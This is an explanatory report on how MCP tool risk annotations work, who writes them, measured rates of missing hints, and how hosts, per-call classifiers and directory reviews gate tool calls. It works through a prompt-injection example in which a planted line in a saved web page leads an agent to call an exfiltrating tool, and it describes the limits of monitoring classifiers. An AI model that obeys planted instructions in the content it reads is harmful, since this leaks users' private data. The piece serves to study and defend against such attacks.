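# Who should label the risk of AI agent tools: server authors, host applications, administrators or third parties

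## What is a tool risk label, and who writes it today?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as searching a mailbox, editing a file or booking a meeting, as well as writing text. To take an action, the model outputs a request for a *tool*, a named function with a description and a set of inputs, and other software runs the function. Some tools only look up information, but others delete records, send messages or spend money, and people who give an agent those tools usually want a chance to refuse a call before it runs. A *risk label* is a statement about what a tool can do, such as "read-only" or "destructive", that helps software decide whether a call needs a person's approval.

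Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. It lets an AI application discover and call tools offered by separate programs, regardless of who wrote them. In November 2026, Anthropic put the number of MCP connectors for its Claude assistant at more than 10,000, according to ITmedia's *MCPサーバがスキルも提供する「Skills over MCP」 ClaudeとClaude Codeで何ができる？*, a Japanese trade report. Under MCP, whoever writes such a program also writes the risk labels for its tools, and the protocol doesn't require anyone to check them. This is why some propose giving the job to the company that makes the AI application, the organization whose staff use it, or an outside body such as a registry.

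### From a list of tools to a finished call

The *host* is the application the user works in, such as a chat app or a code editor. It runs the model and forwards the model's tool calls. A *server* is the program that offers the tools, and it may run on the user's own laptop. In MCP's documents, the *client* is the component inside the host that exchanges messages with a server, so the host has to comply with any rule for clients.

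A hypothetical notes server has three tools. `search_notes` finds notes that contain a given word. `delete_note` erases a note. `export_note` takes a note's number and copies the note for use elsewhere. A user asks the agent to find whatever she wrote about her lease.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the chapter on tools in the current specification, describes what happens next. The host sends the server a `tools/list` request. The server returns a definition of each tool, with its name, a description in ordinary language, a schema for its inputs and, if the tool's author supplied it, a field named `annotations`, which holds the risk labels. The host passes the definitions to the model, which selects `search_notes` and supplies the word "lease". The tool has not run yet, and the host can forward the call at once, refuse it, or show an *approval prompt*, a question that stops the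 call until a person allows or refuses it. To go ahead with the call, the host sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and inputs. The server then runs its code and returns the result to the host, which passes it to the model.

A host uses a tool's risk label after the model chooses the tool and before the host sends the `tools/call` request. The specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a call, and that hosts ask for confirmation of "sensitive operations". A host that follows this advice needs some way to tell a sensitive operation from a harmless one. The overview of the previous revision, Model Context Protocol (2025), was stricter. It required hosts to obtain the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool, because tools amount to "arbitrary code execution". Read literally, that rule leaves very little use for a risk label, because the user must approve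 every call. Labels start to matter once users can consent in advance to a whole class of tools, most obviously "read-only" ones.

This kind of label applies to a tool as a whole, so it is the same for every call. For example, `delete_note` has the same label whether a call deletes an empty draft or ten years of diary entries. The protocol's messages carry definitions, inputs and results but not the tool's code, so the host also gets the label secondhand.

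A tool's risk label can also change, because a server can change its tool list. Since the revision of 28 July 2026, each list has an expiry time, so a host can reuse its copy until then instead of requesting the list again. The specification's example is five minutes. The same revision made each request independent, with no opening handshake or session, according to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). It also changed how a server can pause during a call to ask the user a question. The database company Supabase welcomed this as a way to ask before running a query that would delete data, though the server's author still decides when to ask.

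### The four hints

The protocol's revision of 26 March 2025 added the annotations field. It contains a display title and four true-or-false entries, each with "hint" in its name. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026), a post on the protocol's blog, gives the meaning of each hint, the value a host should assume if the server author omits it, and an example of how a host could use it.

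| Hint | Question | Value if missing | Possible use by the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unmodified? | false | If true, skip the approval prompt |
| `destructiveHint` | If the tool makes changes, can they destroy something, as opposed to only adding? | true | If true, show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Can the host safely repeat a call with the same inputs? | false | If true, retry after a failure |
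| `openWorldHint` | Does the tool deal with an open-ended set of outside parties? | true | If true, examine the output for untrusted content |

The hints interact. For example, `destructiveHint` matters mostly when a tool is not read-only, according to the Model Context Protocol's C# reference pages, because a read-only tool changes nothing. `openWorldHint` is the most ambiguous of the four. Hungerford and her co-authors point out that "external" may mean anything beyond a company's network or anything beyond one laptop, depending on where the server runs. An author who writes the hint once for every future installation cannot know which meaning will apply.

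The defaults in the missing-value column are deliberately cautious. A host that follows them assumes that a tool with no hints may modify or destroy things, do further damage if called again, and interact with outside systems. The protocol's designers wanted hints to be optional so that servers would stay easy to write, and they wanted hosts to stay safe when hints were missing.

Under these defaults, a host already treats a tool with no hints as the worst case, so an explicit `destructiveHint: true` gives it no new information. Only the reassuring values (read-only, non-destructive, safe to repeat, closed to the outside) change a compliant host's behavior, and those are also the values a dishonest author would want to write.

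Suppose the notes server's author correctly declares `search_notes` read-only but gives `delete_note` no hints. By default, a host treats a tool without hints as destructive. That is right for `delete_note`, but the host would treat an unlabeled search tool the same way, and many servers ship with no hints. The author also declares `export_note` read-only, even though its code uploads the note to an outside address.

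The developer of `export_note` may have labeled it read-only without malicious intent, reasoning that exporting leaves every note unchanged. But the read-only hint covers changes to the tool's environment, and creating a file on somebody else's machine is hard to describe as no change. Leaving `openWorldHint` at its default of true would not fix the problem, because "read-only and open-world" also accurately describes a web search. A host that sees the pair therefore has no particular reason to suspect that private text is leaving.

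In MCP, "destructive" contrasts with "additive", so an upload, which only adds, is not destructive. Approval prompts need a wider definition, in which a tool is destructive if at least one possible call has an effect that is hard to undo, such as deleting data, sending a message or moving money. `export_note` is destructive in this wider sense because nobody can recall the copy.

### Untrusted, unless the server is trusted

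MCP's designers saw the problem of false labels from the start. Under the current specification, released in July 2026, "clients MUST consider tool annotations to be untrusted unless they come from trusted servers." The capitalized MUST marks a requirement rather than a recommendation, which would use SHOULD. The November 2025 overview had the same principle in slightly softer words. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which lists the differences between the two revisions, has no entry for the four hints or the rule. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) gives 30 March 2027 as the due date for the next revision.

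Model Context Protocol's *ToolAnnotationsSchema*, a TypeScript reference page, is stricter than the specification. It states that clients should never base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers. The specification's rule is about how far to trust annotations, so a host could comply by distrusting a hint somewhat and using it anyway, which the reference page rules out.

Reviewers argued over this point when the hints were still a proposal. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's two creators, agreed that the information would be very useful if a client could trust it, but asked what a client should do with such a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, including the display title but especially hints about what a tool does.

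The two objections differ slightly. Spahr-Summers asked what the feature is for. Hosmer thought clients should do nothing with the flag, and that a hint has value only where the host already has reason to believe the server. The specification ended up with a compromise, which Hungerford and colleagues describe. It calls every annotation a hint, requires clients to distrust hints by default, and lets each client decide how much weight to give them based on what it knows about the server.

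On the most important decision, whether to skip a prompt, the compromise is closer to Hosmer's position than it first appears. Hungerford and her co-authors concede that a host can't act on a read-only hint from an untrusted server, because skipping a prompt makes sense only if the host believes the hint. A host can still display a title from such a server, since the worst outcome is a bad name on the screen. The best answer to Spahr-Summers's question is that a company running its own servers behind its own login system can base real policy on the hints, because it knows who wrote them.

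The compromise leaves the host to decide what counts as "trusted". According to the same post, most clients trust any server the user has installed and make no further distinctions. If so, the rule does little where it is needed most. The user who installed the notes server to search her notes would be treated by her host as having also vouched for the label on `export_note`. She probably never saw that label. As of March 2026, according to the post, no MCP client displayed the hints in its approval prompts.

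### What a label decides, and what it cannot stop

A host or an organization can use a label in three ways. The most common is to skip the confirmation prompt for a tool that a trusted server declares read-only. The second is to warn the user, for example by listing what will be deleted when the agent tries to call `delete_note`. The third is to block tools. Hungerford and colleagues give the example of a rule that uses the hints as one of several inputs and disables open-world tools in any session that has already accessed private data. GitHub offers a cruder version, a read-only mode for its MCP server, which about 17 percent of users turn on.

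All of these consequences depend on the label being right. Enforcement, by contrast, limits what the tool's code can do, however the tool is labeled. Suppose the notes server runs on the user's laptop inside a *sandbox*, a restricted environment, that blocks its network access. If `export_note` tries to upload a note, the upload fails, so the false label does no harm. Without the sandbox, the host reads the "read-only" label and skips the prompt, and the tool uploads the note. Hungerford and her co-authors therefore recommend network controls or a sandbox for anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool cannot leak data, and hints only for decisions that can tolerate some of them being wrong.

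This is good advice, but labels are still useful. When a server runs on its author's own machines, a firewall on the user's side can't stop those machines from passing on data they have received. The host can only decide whether to call the tool, and to do that it needs some idea of what the tool does.

The approval prompt holds a call back until the user approves it, but a label usually determines whether the prompt appears. When it does appear, the user can judge only what it shows. The specification recommends displaying a tool's inputs before the call, partly to prevent data leaks. For `export_note`, the input is a note's number. The outside address is in the server's code, so even a user who reads the prompt carefully learns nothing about the upload.

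A correct label can also mislead, because risk depends on which tools an agent holds at the same time. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. Language models follow instructions they find in text and cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from an attacker's. Suppose one of the saved notes is a web page to which an attacker has added a line telling the agent to export the lease. When `search_notes` returns the page, the model follows the instruction and calls `export_note`. The attack works even though the label on `search_notes` is accurate. Researchers have demonstrated a similar chain with a malicious calendar invitation, a calendar server and a tool that runs code. In both cases, no label on a single tool would have described the danger, which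 is one reason a Model Context Protocol (MCP) interest group is now reviewing the protocol's four hints together with several proposals for new ones.

### The other candidates

Anyone else who wants to label `export_note` correctly has to find out about the upload without relying on the tool author's word. Three other parties could write the label. A *host-assigned label* comes from the maker of the host application, or from the host itself when it works out a label automatically, and applies to the people who use that application. An organization sets an *administrator label* for its own users, either in the host's settings or in a *gateway*, a program between hosts and servers that filters or changes the traffic. A *third-party label* comes from someone who has no part in the call and publishes the label for others to use, such as a registry (a public catalog of servers), a company that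 scans servers for security problems, a research group or a community of volunteers.

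## How often are the servers' own labels missing or wrong?

A server's label can be missing, as with `delete_note`, whose author wrote no hints. It can be present but uninformative, giving the host nothing to act on. Or it can be false, as with `export_note`, which its author declared read-only although it uploads the user's note. A missing label on a harmless tool usually causes only an unnecessary prompt, whereas a false "read-only" label removes a prompt that the user needed.

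Anyone can find missing and uninformative hints by requesting a server's tool list. Finding a false hint requires reading the tool's code or watching what the tool does. Three studies from 2026 give usable counts of missing hints, but none gives a rate for false ones.

### Tools with no hints at all

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, made the largest count. They copied the whole official registry on 27 July 2026 and kept the latest version of each of its 18,688 servers. About half of these, 9,234, had a remote address, meaning that the server runs on its operator's machines and hosts reach it over the internet. They sent each address a `tools/list` request without logging in, and did not call any tools. 4,838 servers returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291 tools and a median of 11 per server. Nearly all the other servers failed to connect.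 For each tool, they recorded the four hints and whether each was absent or explicitly set to "false".

At least one hint was present on 74.0 percent of the tools, and all four were present on 61.7 percent. One publisher, listed in the registry as io.github.pipeworx-io, raises both figures considerably. It runs 1,274 of the responding servers and supplies 44,227 of the tools (45 percent), and every one of those tools has all four hints. Without this publisher, 52.8 percent of the tools have at least one hint and 30.3 percent have all four. These lower figures are the better guide to what server authors usually do, because they aren't skewed by a single publisher's practice.

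The census left out servers that users install and run on their own machines. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) sampled 400 of these at random from 7,258 active local servers on npm, the main public repository of JavaScript packages, and published the seed so that others could repeat the draw. A program launched each server once, without credentials or repairs. Only 195 started properly, while 150 failed to complete the opening exchange of messages, 53 needed credentials, and two packages were unavailable.

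The 195 working servers offered 2,766 tools, of which 58.8 percent had no hints. All but one of the servers connected to Afsar's program using a version of the protocol that already included the hints, so old software doesn't explain why they were missing.

All 194 servers with at least one tool had hints on either every tool (72 servers) or none (122 servers). Afsar cautions that this result is compatible with a true rate of partly labeled servers of up to 1.53 percent, and that an earlier, unreleased run found four. Still, the result suggests that authors decide about hints once for a server rather than tool by tool.

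That pattern also makes the 58.8 percent figure less stable than you would expect from 2,766 tools. The largest server offered 300 of them, so a single author's decision could move the figure by almost 11 percentage points. 63 percent of servers had no hints.

Afsar ran the same program on 24 hand-picked reference and popular servers and found hints missing from 41.5 percent of tools, a much smaller share than in the random draw. Afsar attributes this to curated samples containing many reference servers, which tend to have hints. The result suggests that popular servers are better labeled, in which case most users would see few gaps, but 24 hand-picked servers are too few to support a claim about popular servers in general.

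### Hints that don't help the host

Many of the hints that do exist are uninformative, most clearly `destructiveHint`, which has no meaning on a read-only tool. Trofimov and Novikov found it on 65.8 percent of tools, but most of those were also marked read-only. Only 12.9 percent of all tools had a `destructiveHint` that applied, and 3.1 percent of all tools had one that marked them as destructive. Excluding the large publisher changes these figures only slightly, to 11.7 and 3.2 percent.

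Under the protocol's defaults, a delete tool without hints already counts as destructive, so the 3.1 percent is not evidence that authors are hiding destructive tools. It matters more whether the labels on the remaining 9.8 percent are right. Their authors declare that these tools make changes but destroy nothing, and a host might skip a prompt because of that.

Hints can also come from a template. Each of the four hints can be true, false or absent, which allows 81 combinations, and 66 of them occur in the census. One combination (read-only, non-destructive, safe to repeat, open to outside parties) covers 39.9 percent of all tools but 7.3 percent of those outside the large publisher, which implies that the publisher gives roughly four fifths of its tools the same four values. A value copied across tens of thousands of tools isn't evidence that anyone considered each tool, though the values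 may well be correct if most of the publisher's tools look things up.

Among servers with hints and several tools, 76.7 percent give different tools different combinations of hints. These distinctions are coarse, though, and on a typical server the most common combination covers about four fifths of the tools.

### Destructive tools with no warning

These counts give a missing hint on a weather lookup the same weight as one on a tool that drops a database. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines destructive tools specifically, using source code rather than the servers' tool lists. It defines "destructive" broadly, as able to do something hard to undo, including overwriting data and running arbitrary commands.

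The official registry links to 29,242 GitHub repositories, of which 17,554 met the study's conditions (public, still maintained, not a copy of another project, and written in Python, TypeScript or JavaScript). Yao and colleagues took the 200 with the most stars and 800 at random from the rest. A program found 16,711 tools in the code and flagged 1,995 as possibly destructive, based on signs such as a verb like "delete" in the name, a destructive hint, or a warning in the description that the action is permanent. The researchers set aside the 100 flagged tools they had used to develop the program and drew a sample of 366 from the others. Two language models from different companies classified each tool independently, and a third settled their disagreements. The models classified 269 of the 366 tools as destructive.

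The sample deliberately over-represents popular repositories, so the estimates are weighted. Each of the 200 popular repositories counts as one, and each of the 800 random ones represents about 22 repositories. The weights also account for how many of the flagged tools of each kind the researchers read. For example, among tools where the program had found no protection, each one read from a popular repository represents about 7 tools, and each one from a random repository about 123. The estimated share for a category is the total weight of its destructive tools divided by the total weight of all destructive tools.

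| Protection on the server's side, by default | Estimated share of destructive tools (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| No confirmation and no destructive hint | 70% (43–88) |
| A destructive hint only | 20% (6–44) |
| A confirmation that the model can supply itself | 8.9% (4.4–16) |
| The server asks the user, but runs the tool anyway if the host can't relay the question | 0.2% |
| The server refuses unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

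The first two rows total 90 percent, with an interval of 82 to 95. This total is much more reliable than the split between the rows, because the search program missed most destructive tools. When the researchers listed every tool in 40 of the repositories, they found 319 destructive ones, of which the program had flagged 54. Many of the others were hard to spot because the code registered them through a wrapper or generated them from a table.

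The program was also more likely to flag a tool that had a destructive hint, so the flagged tools were better labeled than the rest. Among flagged tools alone, under a simpler weighting, 38 percent had neither protection and 37 percent had only the hint. The share with neither rises to 70 percent because of the missed tools, which belong to 17 repositories. Leaving out any one of those repositories keeps the 90 percent total between 87 and 91 percent, but it can considerably change the split between tools with neither protection and tools with only the hint. It's safe to conclude that most destructive tools have no server-side confirmation, but the 70 percent figure for tools that also lack a warning label is a rough estimate.

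Two people checked the models' classifications by labeling 60 of the tools without seeing the models' answers. They agreed with the models on the kind of protection for 58 tools, and on whether the tool was destructive for 51 of the 56 where they were sure. In all five disagreements, the models had labeled as destructive an action that the people thought was reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project. The study therefore somewhat overcounts destructive tools.

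Some server authors build safeguards into a tool's code instead of its label. MCP's elicitation feature lets a server ask the user a question through the host. Yao and colleagues read all 36 sampled repositories that mention it and found 168 tools that ask by default before doing something destructive. If the host can't relay the question, 38 of these refuse to run, 100 fall back on a flag that the model can set for itself, and 30 proceed without asking. One server, which controls the mapping program QGIS, leaves confirmation to the host. According to its instructions, it skips its own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves".

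### Why the three figures differ

| | Trofimov and Novikov | Afsar | Yao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 4,838 remote servers that answered | 195 local servers that started | 1,000 code repositories |
| Tools counted | All | All | Destructive only |
| Evidence | Hints the server sends | Hints the server sends | Source code |
| Weighting | Every tool counts once | Every tool counts once, from a random draw of servers | Tools stand for all 17,554 eligible repositories |
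| Result | 26.0% have no hints (47.2% without the largest publisher) | 58.8% have no hints | 70% have no destructive hint and no confirmation |

The first two results address nearly the same question, and they differ by less than 12 points once the dominant publisher is removed from the census. Developers of local servers may be less careful about hints, but a few large servers could also produce a gap of that size. Both studies cover only the servers that responded, about half of those tried. Yao and colleagues avoided that limit by reading code, which they could do even if a server required a password or no longer started.

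The 70 percent mixes missing labels with false ones, so it is not a rate of missing labels. Suppose a delete tool's author declares it read-only. Afsar would count the tool as labeled. Yao and colleagues would include it in the 70 percent if it had no confirmation step, because the host gets no warning. Their figure also leaves out unlabeled tools that take a confirmation flag from the model, which are in the table's third row.

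None of the three studies weights tools by how often agents call them, so a tool on a server that nobody has installed counts as much as one that thousands of people use every day. Yao and colleagues do report the popular repositories separately. Those repositories did not label destructive tools better than the rest, since 43 percent of their flagged destructive tools had neither a hint nor a confirmation, compared with 34 percent in the other repositories.

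### How many labels are false?

A census of hints can't show how often they are wrong, however large it is. Trofimov and Novikov would have counted `export_note` as fully annotated because all four of its hints are filled in. They found a read-only declaration on at least 52.8 percent of all tools, or 26.0 percent without the largest publisher, but could not tell which of those declarations were true. They say they measured what servers declare, not how the code behaves. Afsar's program also avoided calling any tool with side effects.

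No published study appears to have measured how often a tool that its author declares read-only actually changes something. The closest figure comes from Yao and colleagues. They estimate that if every host asked for approval before running any tool not annotated as safe, then in 5.4 percent of pairings between a host and a flagged destructive tool, the tool would still run without approval. Including the missed tools raises the estimate to at least 10.6 percent.

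That percentage is the share of destructive tools declared either read-only or non-destructive, so it isn't the rate of false read-only labels. The study also counts sending a message as destructive. MCP's narrower definition excludes actions that only add something, so an honest author could declare an email tool non-destructive and still have it counted here. A host deciding whether to believe a read-only label needs to know what share of those labels are false. If 200 of 1,000 tools are destructive, 500 carry a read-only label, and ten of those labels are on destructive tools, then 5 percent of the destructive tools have a false label, but only 2 percent of the read-only labels are false.

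Some labels are probably false. *Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that MCP doesn't enforce a match between a tool's documentation and its code, and researchers have found many descriptions that misstate what a tool does. These errors needn't be malicious. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) warns against blaming individual maintainers, since documentation often falls behind the code.

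*When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) reports that version 0.22.2 of DBHub, a server that connects agents to databases, changed a database while in read-only mode. Version 0.22.6 refused the same call in all five test runs. The read-only guarantee came from a server setting rather than from `readOnlyHint`, and one case doesn't show how common the problem is. But the tool's definition didn't show the difference between the versions, so even a careful reader of tool lists would have missed it.

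A direct measurement would require running the tools. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) describes a system that does something similar for network access by running tools in a sandbox and comparing the observed traffic with what it predicted from the tools' metadata. In five cases the metadata indicated network access and the traffic confirmed it. In four others the system observed traffic that the metadata hadn't indicated, though the mismatch could also come from the system's own classifier or its choice of which tool to run.

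A test of read-only labels could use the same approach. A researcher would install the notes server in a sandbox with sample notes, call each tool labeled read-only, and compare the files and network traffic before and after. The upload by `export_note` would show up at once. A tool that passed could still be mislabeled, because it might make changes only for inputs the researcher didn't try. The test also works only on servers the researcher can install. In August 2026, according to Afsar, half the servers in the registry were available only remotely, where an outsider can't inspect the machine that runs the tool.

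## How do host applications assign labels themselves?

The maker of a host application usually can't inspect a remote server either. But every tool call passes through the host, so its maker can decide how to handle the call regardless of the server's label. Some hosts ship with a list of known tools. Others compute a score, save the user's decisions, or have a second model judge each call. Anthropic and OpenAI also review servers' labels before listing the servers in their directories. These methods differ a lot in how much they still rely on the server author's claims.

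### Lists of known tools

The simplest method is for the host maker to write the treatment of particular tools into the host's code. One small host, described in summon-claude's *Agent Permissions*, does this for Jira, an issue tracker. It always blocks the tools that write to Jira, such as the one for adding comments. It automatically approves tools whose names begin with "get", "lookup" or "search", plus one other tool listed by its full name. It checks the blocked tools first, so a write tool with a harmless-looking name is still blocked.

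The name rule saves the host maker from listing every lookup tool, but the server's author picks the names. If a host applied this rule to the notes server, it would approve `search_notes` and leave `export_note` to another rule. If the author renamed the export tool `get_note_copy`, the host would approve it too.

Yao and colleagues traced the source code of 41 open-source hosts and found built-in lists in several of them. How a host treats tools that aren't on its list matters more than the list itself. Crush, a coding agent, prompts the user by default and exempts five tools from a Docker product, so if its makers overlook a harmless tool, the user gets an unnecessary prompt. Cherry Studio, a chat application, prompts only for listed tools on its bundled file server, and LobeHub prompts only for certain shell commands and for paths to files with credentials. In both, an ordinary delete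 tool on a server the user has added runs without a prompt.

Host makers can write much more precise rules for tools they built than for tools built by others. In one mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the host approves the file-deleting command `rm` inside the user's working folder but not elsewhere. It can do this because it can read the command and check the path. When it calls a `delete_note` tool on another developer's server, it can see the inputs but can't check what the server does with them.

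### Scores computed by the host

A host can also work out labels for tools its makers have never seen. Spring AI Playground's *MCP Server Safety* documents one such scoring system in detail. The Playground connects to outside servers, rates their tools and offers the chosen ones to its own chat agent and to other hosts. The ratings run from L1 (safe) to L5 (critical), with L0 reserved for the Playground's built-in server.

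The Playground rates a tool by adding up points, mostly from the annotations the server sent. A total of zero gives L1, one gives L2, and so on up to L5 for four or more. The table applies the formula to `export_note`, first with the author's read-only label and then with an accurate one. Both ratings assume the tool has a full description, because gaps in the documentation can add as many as three points.

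| What the score counts | Points | As the author labeled it | Labeled honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not declared read-only | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| Declared destructive | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Declared open-world | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Declared safe to repeat | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Writes to a remote system | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sends user data | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | 1 (L2, low) | 4 (L5, critical) |

So the same code is rated "low" or "critical" depending on how its author describes it. The formula has an entry for sending user data, which `export_note` does, but Spring AI Playground lists that entry among the annotations it reads, and an author who has called the tool read-only is unlikely to declare the upload.

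A few fixed rules override the total. A tool whose name contains a verb such as "delete", "drop" or "wipe" gets L5 regardless of its hints, so `delete_note` is rated correctly even though its author wrote no hints. "Erase" isn't among the documented verbs, so an `erase_note` tool on a local server, accurately labeled destructive and safe to repeat, would get 1 + 2 − 1 = 2 points, or L3.

The Playground also scores the server, mainly from facts that the tool hints can't change, such as its address, its login method and whether a catalog lists it. It rates a remote server L5 if the user typed in the address, the server needs no login and the address matches nothing in the catalog. The host then combines the server's score with the tool's, which would raise `export_note` to L5 on such a server but leave it at L2 on a well-known vendor's server. The server's score is independent evidence about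 the server's origin, but it is weak evidence about any one tool.

The Playground stores a hash of each tool's name, description and input schema, and prompts for a new review if the hash changes. The hash leaves out the annotations, a limitation noted in the documentation. An author could therefore switch `export_note` from "write" to "read-only" after a review without triggering another review.

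Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, also relies on hints, but its rule is simpler. According to Yao and colleagues, it prompts unless the server declares a tool either read-only and non-destructive, or non-destructive and closed to outside parties. VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, normally prompts unless a tool is marked read-only. Both would run `export_note` without prompting. In all three products, the host makes the decision using information that comes mostly from the server author.

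### Choices the user saves

Many hosts let users decide whether a tool may run, then save the decision. In Claude Code, users can write rules that allow a tool, always ask about it or deny it, and deny rules apply in every mode. Anthropic's Claude assistant offers "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked" settings for connected services, and an organization can also choose these settings for all its members.

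The result depends heavily on the default setting. For agents that developers run on its platform, Anthropic sets MCP tools to "always ask" by default, so that a tool newly added to a server can't run without approval. Auxilia, a smaller product with nearly the same three settings, starts every tool at "Always allow", so a delete tool runs without asking unless whoever sets up the agent changes its setting. Auxilia advises them to restrict the write tools before giving the agent to users.

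A saved choice can reflect facts that no server author knows, such as whether a user's notes are recipes or medical records. But the user learns little from the prompt about what the tool does, and if she picks "always allow" the first time `export_note` comes up, she also approves every later upload.

Anthropic reports that users accept 93 percent of Claude Code's manual prompts, so most prompts interrupt someone who then says yes. Anthropic gives this as part of its case for having a model make the decision. The figure doesn't prove that users approve without reading, because most of the calls may be fine.

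### Judging each call instead of each tool

All the labels so far apply to a whole tool. A *per-call classifier* is a model that reads a proposed call and decides whether it may run. On 24 March 2026, Anthropic added one to Claude Code (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*) as an alternative to turning off all permission checks. By November 2026, interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code started with the classifier on.

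Anthropic's documentation gives the order in which Claude Code handles an action in this mode:

1. It applies the user's saved rules, so a matching deny rule blocks the action and a matching allow rule usually approves it.
2. It approves read-only actions and edits to files in the working folder, with a few exceptions.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, which is Claude Sonnet 5 by default.
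4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and carries on. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

When Claude Code itself sends the request, the classifier sees the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, except simple lookups. Anthropic removes tool results from this input so that an attacker can't address the classifier through a web page or file the agent has read.

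The classifier can make distinctions that a tool's label can't. By default, it blocks the irreversible deletion of files that existed before the session but lets the agent delete jobs it created earlier in the session. If the user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks code pushes that it would otherwise allow. When the agent calls `delete_note`, the classifier can consider that the user asked to delete a draft and never mentioned her diary.

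The classifier is meant to block sending sensitive data to an outside address, but a call to `export_note` doesn't show the address, so the classifier has no more evidence of the upload than a user reading the prompt would. Anthropic warns that the mode "does not guarantee safety". Each check also adds a delay and, on some accounts, a charge.

Qwen Code, a coding agent derived from Google's Gemini CLI, made a similar change. Yao and colleagues found that it starts in a mode where a model judges each call, instead of prompting the user as Gemini CLI does.

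### Review before a server enters the directory

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a directory of servers that users can connect to their assistants, and both require a server to have correct hints before they list it. The server's author still writes the label, but the host maker decides whether to accept it.

Anthropic requires every tool to have a title and the applicable hint, either read-only or destructive. It defines "destructive" more broadly than MCP does, to cover any tool that modifies or deletes data. These hints "determine auto-permissions in Claude": read-only tools can run without confirmation on each call, while destructive tools always require it. Missing hints were the most common problem with submissions and accounted for 30 percent of rejections, according to an April 2026 version of Anthropic's Q&A.

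Anthropic also rejects any tool that accepts both read and write requests, so an author can't offer one general `api_request` tool and explain in its description which uses are safe. The only accurate label for a tool that can either fetch or erase a record is the most cautious one. If the author splits it into two tools, the user can approve the one that reads in advance.

By default, Anthropic lists a server after an automatic scan and marks it "Community". It selects some servers for a slower "Verified" review, in which people test every tool. The marks indicate quality to users but don't change how the tools run. A read-only hint can therefore remove a prompt even if it has passed only the automatic scan. Even a human tester might miss the upload by `export_note`, because on a remote server the tester sees the tool's response but not where else the server sends the note.

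OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* define labels more explicitly. They require authors to set three hints (read-only, destructive and open-world) to true or false for every tool. A tool that uploads a file or sends an email is not read-only, and one that sends a message that can't be recalled is destructive. Under these definitions, `export_note`'s author could no longer honestly call it read-only or non-destructive.

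OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* list hints that don't match a tool's behavior as a ground for rejection. One developer quoted such a rejection in the forum post *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*. The quoted passage referred to "one or more" of the tool's annotations but didn't identify which, and it asked for a clear justification of each hint. OpenAI's documentation still required a detailed justification in August 2026, as an older edition of *Plugins* shows, but the guidelines had dropped that requirement by October. Authors can now appeal if the automated review objects to a hint.

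After approval, OpenAI scans published servers daily and compares each tool's description, schema and annotations with the approved version, according to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*. If a change fails the automated checks, the old definition stays in use and the server author's other updates can still go ahead. OpenAI would therefore recheck a tool whose label changed from "write" to "read-only", unlike Spring AI Playground. But OpenAI keeps only the definition, not a copy of the server's code. If a server author later added a secret upload to an accurately labelled `export_note` without changing its definition, the scan would miss it.

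Directory review also covers only servers that authors submit. Users can connect both companies' assistants to other servers, whose hints have not gone through this review.

### What hosts do by default

These mechanisms matter only in hosts that use them. Yao and colleagues chose 41 popular open-source hosts, including 25 applications and 16 software development kits (SDKs), the libraries that programmers use to build their own agents. An AI coding agent traced what each host does with an ordinary MCP tool call in a fresh installation or, for an SDK, in the simplest documented use. A second agent from a different company independently traced 20 of the hosts and reached the same result for each.

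| Default for an ordinary tool call | Applications | SDKs |
|---|---|---|
| The host prompts the user | 7 | 0 |
| The host decides from the server's hints (Codex CLI) | 1 | 0 |
| A classifier decides (Qwen Code) | 1 | 0 |
| No approval step | 16 | 16 |

A destructive hint changed nothing on the path the agents traced in 39 of the 41 hosts, all except Codex CLI and Qwen Code. Seven of these, including VS Code, Gemini CLI and the editor Zed, would have prompted for approval without it. The other 32, including Cline, LibreChat and n8n, had no approval step and ignored the hint.

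The researchers ran seven hosts against a test server with a tool called `delete_note`, which was marked destructive, and asked each agent to delete a note titled "old draft". The coding agent opencode and four SDKs deleted the note without an approval prompt. Crush and Codex CLI, run interactively, showed an approval dialog first.

The SDK results need care because SDK makers expect programmers to add approval steps themselves. Twelve of the 16 SDKs support this through either a dedicated option that is off by default or a general hook that runs code before each call, so a finished application built on one of them may well ask for approval. The results also depend on which hosts are included. When Yao and colleagues added seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, the share of application-tool pairs in which a destructive tool would run with no approval step fell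 from 60.7 to 47.5 percent. This drop implies that almost none of the pairs with those seven lacked an approval step, though the researchers relied on documentation for them and couldn't read the code.

*An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) covers a much larger group of 1,723 GitHub applications, each with at least ten stars. A language model classified each application using up to 20 relevant source files per question. Of the 1,714 applications that could be classified on this point, 638 (37.2 percent) had a step that stops a tool call until the user answers. In a manual check of 30 applications, the model's classifications were 96.5 percent accurate across all the features studied.

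Far more of the applications, 77.2 percent, had a way to switch servers or tools on and off in advance. The switch is a crude label with only two values, and once a tool is on, the model can call it any number of times. One in five applications had neither a switch nor an approval step.

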